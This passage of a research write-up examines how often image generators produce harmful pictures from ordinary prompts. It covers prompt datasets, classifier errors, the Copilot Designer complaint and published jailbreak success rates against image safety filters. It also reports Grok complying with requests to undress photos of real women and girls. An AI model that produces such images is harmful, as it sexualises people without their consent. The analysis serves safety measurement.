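A score of 65% would then mean that raters can identify about 30% of the discovered prompts. A score well below 50% would mean that raters find the discovered prompts more ordinary than the real ones, perhaps because a language model writes tidy sentences while people type lists of keywords. Such a score would suggest that the discovered prompts are too polished, and it would not be evidence that users write that way.

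A score of 50% is informative only if the raters were trying. The test should therefore include some pairs in which the discovered prompt is gibberish, since attentive raters should nearly always judge these pairs correctly. Several people should also judge each pair, because an average of 50% could come from raters guessing on every pair, or from all of them choosing the logged prompt in half the pairs and the discovered prompt in the other half. In the second case the prompts differ visibly, but this can't be seen from the average.

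The test also needs enough pairs. Chance alone would usually give a score between 45% and 55% with 400 independent pairs, but between about 28% and 72% with 20, so a score near 50% from 20 pairs would be weak evidence either way. Adding raters doesn't make up for a shortage of prompts, because they all judge the same examples.

Testers would have to decide whether to match the pairs by subject. Without matching, raters may pick a prompt about a cat over one about a battlefield because cats are a more common request, which is a legitimate part of typicality. Matching the subjects would isolate the wording, so both versions are worth running. The matched version could also settle the question of style in *From Seed to Harvest*. If raters picked out the original Nibbler prompts 60% of the time and the machine versions 80%, the rewriting would have made the prompts noticeably less natural.

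Even a perfect result would show only that the prompts are plausible. Raters can recognize the kind of thing people type, but only usage records can show how often people type it.

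## What users of deployed image generators actually type

Public collections of real prompts come mostly from chat servers and sharing websites, where users could see one another's work. The largest services keep their logs private. The public collections are good evidence of how people write prompts, but much weaker evidence of how often ordinary users receive harmful images.

### Length, repetition and subjects

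*DiffusionDB* comes from the official Stable Diffusion server on Discord, a chat platform, where people typed prompts and a bot replied with images. Many of them had access before the model's public release, so they were probably enthusiasts rather than beginners. Xie and colleagues compared the *DiffusionDB* prompts with prompts posted on Midjourney's Discord server over four weeks in mid-2022.

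Image prompts are much longer than web searches. The median was 26 terms on the Stable Diffusion server and 20 on Midjourney, compared with about two for a search query. Many prompts are still short. In *DiffusionDB*, the most common lengths are around 6 to 12 tokens. There is another peak at 75 tokens because many users typed past Stable Diffusion's limit.

People also revise their prompts. Xie and colleagues found a median of five prompts per session on the Stable Diffusion server, with a median of five terms changed from one prompt to the next. Sometimes users swapped a single word, such as "red" for "blue" or "cat" for "dog", apparently to see what would happen. Because users try many variations on the same idea, a harmful wording close to a common request may reach more people than its own frequency suggests.

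Exact repetition is common, although different people seldom type the same prompt. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied a later collection from CivitAI, a website where people share image models and the pictures they make with them. The repeat rates below follow from the published totals:

| Source | Period | Prompts | Repeats of an earlier prompt |
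|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | June–July 2022 | 145,074 | 15% |
| Stable Diffusion server | 2022 | 2,208,019 | 18% |
| CivitAI | October 2023–April 2024 | 5,864,047 | 53% |

The CivitAI repeat rate may be inflated. That collection has one record per image, so a request that produced four images may count as four prompts. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic also removed punctuation and common words before comparing prompts, which makes more of them identical. The repeat rate rises from 40% to 55% in their monthly figures, although they describe it as steady at 40–50%.

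A raw count can make a prompt look more popular than it is. The most frequent prompt on the Stable Diffusion server appeared 1,010 times, all from one person, while "cat" appeared 174 times from 69 people. Estimating how typical a prompt is therefore requires counting users as well as submissions. The accidental harm rate, which weights each prompt's harm rate by how often people type it, must still include repeats, because each one can produce a new harmful image.

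The wording of prompts on CivitAI became more formulaic over the seven months, and the trend held when De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic compared equal numbers of prompts from each month. Users increasingly reused the same popular tags, while their topics changed little. A measure of typicality based on old prompts can therefore become outdated even if people still want the same kinds of picture.

The style is repetitive, but the subjects vary widely. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) extracted 31,537 characters, objects and other visual subjects from requests to a commercial image platform and found that 93.1% appeared in only one prompt. That share would probably be lower in a larger sample, but it suggests that a tester who checks only popular subjects will miss much of what people request.

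#### Requests in 2026

In the most recent large study, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 in which people used Google's Nano Banana image models. The conversations contained 5.2 million prompts. People designed logos and restaurant menus, put products on white backgrounds, rearranged furniture in pictures of their rooms, and added themselves to football broadcasts.

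Many of these requests are to edit a picture the user has uploaded, so the words are only part of the request. Tucker-Ray and colleagues give the example of someone who uploads a photo of a dog and one of a world leader, and types "make this look like this". The text is fluent and harmless, but nobody can tell from it what the picture will show, and with two other photos the same request could be abusive. A test of whether such a prompt looks harmless has to include the uploaded images.

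### How many requests are sexual or violent

The Stable Diffusion server banned sexual and violent images, and a filter blurred the ones it detected, but some still got through. *DiffusionDB* provides an automatic safety score for every prompt and image, but its main text does not report what share of them are unsafe overall.

The scores are also unreliable. When the dataset's creators checked a sample by hand, only 36% of the flagged prompts were unsafe, and they estimated that the classifier caught 67% of all unsafe prompts. If it flags $F$ prompts, the number that are really unsafe is about

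$$F \times \frac{0.36}{0.67} \approx 0.54F.$$

For images, the corresponding figures were 32% and 30%, so the number flagged happens to be close to the true number, even though most of the flagged images are harmless. The image classifier also looked only for sexual content, not violence. Even an accurate count would cover only a place where such requests were against the rules.

CivitAI allows users to post adult images. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) examined the site's labels for more than 40 million images and found that the share labelled "not safe for work" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. This label appears to cover everything above the mildest of five levels, and that mildest level is roughly equivalent to a PG film rating, so many of the labelled images may be fairly tame. Users also choose which images to post, and the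 classifiers that help assign the labels are more likely to wrongly flag pictures of women.

These sources don't show what share of requests to ChatGPT or Gemini are sexual or violent. A site's rules affect both who uses it and what they ask for, so neither a server that bans adult images nor a site full of them is a good guide to what people request from a general-purpose service.

### I2P and Unsafe Diffusion

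Many experiments on discovered prompts start from I2P, a collection of prompts that real people wrote. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) searched the prompt-sharing website Lexica for 26 words and phrases related to seven kinds of harm, such as violence and self-harm. They took up to 250 prompts for each term, which gave them 4,703 different prompts. Lexica matched the search terms to the pictures, not the prompts, so a prompt could enter the collection without mentioning anything harmful.

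Stable Diffusion generated ten images from each prompt. Automatic classifiers flagged 39% of the images as inappropriate, with rates from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking content.

The 39% rate is far too high to be an estimate of the accidental harm rate. Lexica's search favoured prompts that had already produced a picture resembling something harmful, so a high rate was likely when the prompts were run again. Many of the people who wrote the prompts may also have wanted those pictures. To calculate how much such prompts contribute to accidental harm, a researcher would need to know what share of ordinary requests resemble them, and I2P provides no evidence about that. At a 39% rate, such prompts would produce inappropriate images in 0.39% of all requests if the share were 1%, but in only 0.0039% if it were 0.01%.

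*Unsafe Diffusion* (2023) tested four image models on four sets of prompts and found that 14.56% of all the images were unsafe. Three of the sets were meant to produce harmful images and came from the message board 4chan, from Lexica, and from templates that the researchers filled in. The fourth consisted of ordinary photo captions. An average over such different sets depends heavily on their relative sizes. For example, if harm-related prompts had a rate of 20% and captions 1%, the same models would have an overall rate of 10.5% with equal numbers of each, but 2.9% with nine captions for every harm-related prompt.

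#### Counting a trigger in real prompts

*Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) comes closer to the right calculation, though for a different problem. It studies phrases that make an image model reproduce pictures from its training data. The researchers searched 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts and found 818 that contained such a phrase, or about 0.045%. They tested 15 of the shortest, and 7 produced a memorized image.

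If the rate of 7 in 15 held for all 818 prompts, about one prompt in 4,700 would produce such an image. But short prompts may be unusually effective because they contain little besides the phrase, and a sample of 15 is consistent with a true rate between about 21% and 73%. A researcher studying harmful images could use the same two steps, preferably with a random sample of the matching prompts. The result would be a minimum because it would cover only the triggers the researcher already knew about.

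### Harmful images from ordinary wording

The best-known complaint about accidental harm concerns Copilot Designer, a Microsoft image generator that used OpenAI's technology. In March 2024, CNBC reported that Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who did not work on the product, had written to the company's board and to the US Federal Trade Commission. Jones had found that short, everyday phrases could produce sexualised or violent pictures. Some of the images generated from a phrase that referred only to a road accident included a scantily dressed woman, and phrases that named a political position produced frightening or bloody scenes.

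Microsoft replied it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had internal channels for reporting them. It soon blocked several of the phrases and said it was strengthening its filters to reduce misuse. "Misuse" is an odd word for typing a plain phrase about a road accident, which anyone might do for innocent reasons.

The case is good evidence that ordinary wording could produce harmful images on a widely available service. It does not show how often this happened to users, because Jones was testing the tool for faults and kept the failures. Blocking a phrase does not change the image model, so similar requests in other words might still produce harmful images.

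Schramowski and colleagues found something similar in a more systematic test of Stable Diffusion. For each of 50 countries, they generated 100 images from a two-word prompt that paired the nationality with a neutral word for the human form. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, and for Japan over 75% did. The training data probably explain much of this. Of the 100 training images closest to the Japanese phrase, 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% for the 50 countries.

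Either a student who wants a diagram of average body sizes or someone who wants nudes could type these prompts. But Schramowski and colleagues chose the wording because it was ambiguous, and their count included images that Stable Diffusion's filter would have caught. The test therefore shows a fault in the model, but users of a filtered service would see such images less often.

Models that users have modified can fail on even simpler prompts. Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded models on CivitAI one-word prompts for a man and a woman. The women in the images were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. This was a small demonstration. People who download one of these models may well know what it tends to draw, but those who use it through another company's app might not know.

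### Documented misuse

The largest recent case involved Grok, xAI's chatbot. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked it to edit photos of real women and girls to make them appear to be wearing less clothing. Reuters counted 102 such requests in ten minutes on January 2, 2026, and found that Grok fully complied with at least 21. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

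Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation on January 12. That week, X announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

The requests that Reuters described were plain instructions, which users posted publicly under other people's photos. Grok often complied, so users did not need gibberish or disguised wording. The harm came from applying an ordinary editing request to a photo of someone who had not agreed to it. Requests to change clothing are also common in legitimate use. In the Gemini study by Tucker-Ray and colleagues, they appeared in 35% of conversations from Bangladesh, the country with the highest rate, and many people use such edits to try on outfits or sell clothes. A filter that checks only the wording would have trouble distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones.

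Other people who want abusive images change the model instead of the prompt. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied a 4chan community that makes fake nude pictures. Its members shared 4,216 working links to models, 1,451 of them to models that their publishers described as sexual or otherwise unsafe for work. Some were small add-on files that teach a model to draw a particular person, and 98.6% of the sexual ones targeted female celebrities. One archive offered nearly all the unsafe models, and 63% of those in the archive had been deleted at least once from the site that first hosted them. A user who runs such a model on a home computer doesn't have to get past a service's filter, and so has little reason to look for unusual wording.

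Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, tested plain requests for harmful images on five open image models with the external filters switched off. They used a language model to turn news captions into openly harmful prompts. Human raters reviewed 1,500 of the resulting images and found harmful content in 89.2% of those from gore prompts, 47.6% from sexual prompts and 34.5% from self-harm prompts. These are laboratory results, but they show that someone with an open model can often get a harmful image just by asking for it.

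Even where filters are present, simple wording can come fairly close to the best automated attacks. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested both on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with four images per prompt. The most effective kind of natural-language attempt succeeded 71.5% of the time on average, compared with 86.6% for the best optimised method.

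None of these cases required gibberish, but attackers may still use it in others. Journalists can easily find plain requests on a public social network, whereas someone with a string that reliably defeats a commercial filter has good reason to keep it private, since the company could block it. The public record therefore probably overstates how much misuse relies on plain wording, but plain wording has clearly been enough to cause harm on a large scale.

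### What developers have not published

Complaints are a poor measure of how often image generators accidentally produce harmful images. If a service delivered 20 such images a day and one recipient in 100 complained, the company would receive one report every five days, and the public might never hear of any. Reports could also rise because a newspaper has covered the problem, even if the model hasn't changed.

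A developer can do better because it has the requests and the images, but the published tests mostly measure other things. OpenAI's violation rates for Images 2.0, for example, come from prompts written to break its rules. Google's Gemini study, by Tucker-Ray and colleagues, uses real traffic, but it includes only conversations that fit five categories of benign use and does not examine the resulting images. The study therefore gives neither the share of requests that were harmful nor the rate of harmful images.

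Privacy is an obstacle, but the Gemini study suggests a way around it. Its statistics satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one conversation can affect the published results. Here, adding or removing a conversation could change the probability of any result by at most about 4%. A common way to publish a count with this guarantee is to add random noise, which would shift the count by about 25 on average. If one in 10,000 of the 2.1 million conversations had included an accidental harmful image, the true count would be 210, and the published figure would typically be within about 12% of it.

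Classifier errors would be a bigger problem. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would add about 21,000 false alarms to the 210 real cases. To correct for these errors, people would have to check a sample of the flagged images, which the Gemini study's privacy rules did not allow. A developer could ask some users for permission, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, who may have something to hide.

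The developer would also have to work out what each user wanted, because the log contains the same prompt and image whether the user was pleased or upset. The user's next prompt may help, for example if they respond to a nude by immediately asking for the figure to be clothed or by asking for ten more. But an upset user may close the window instead, and a developer with only a log of prompts cannot tell them apart from a user who got what they wanted and left.
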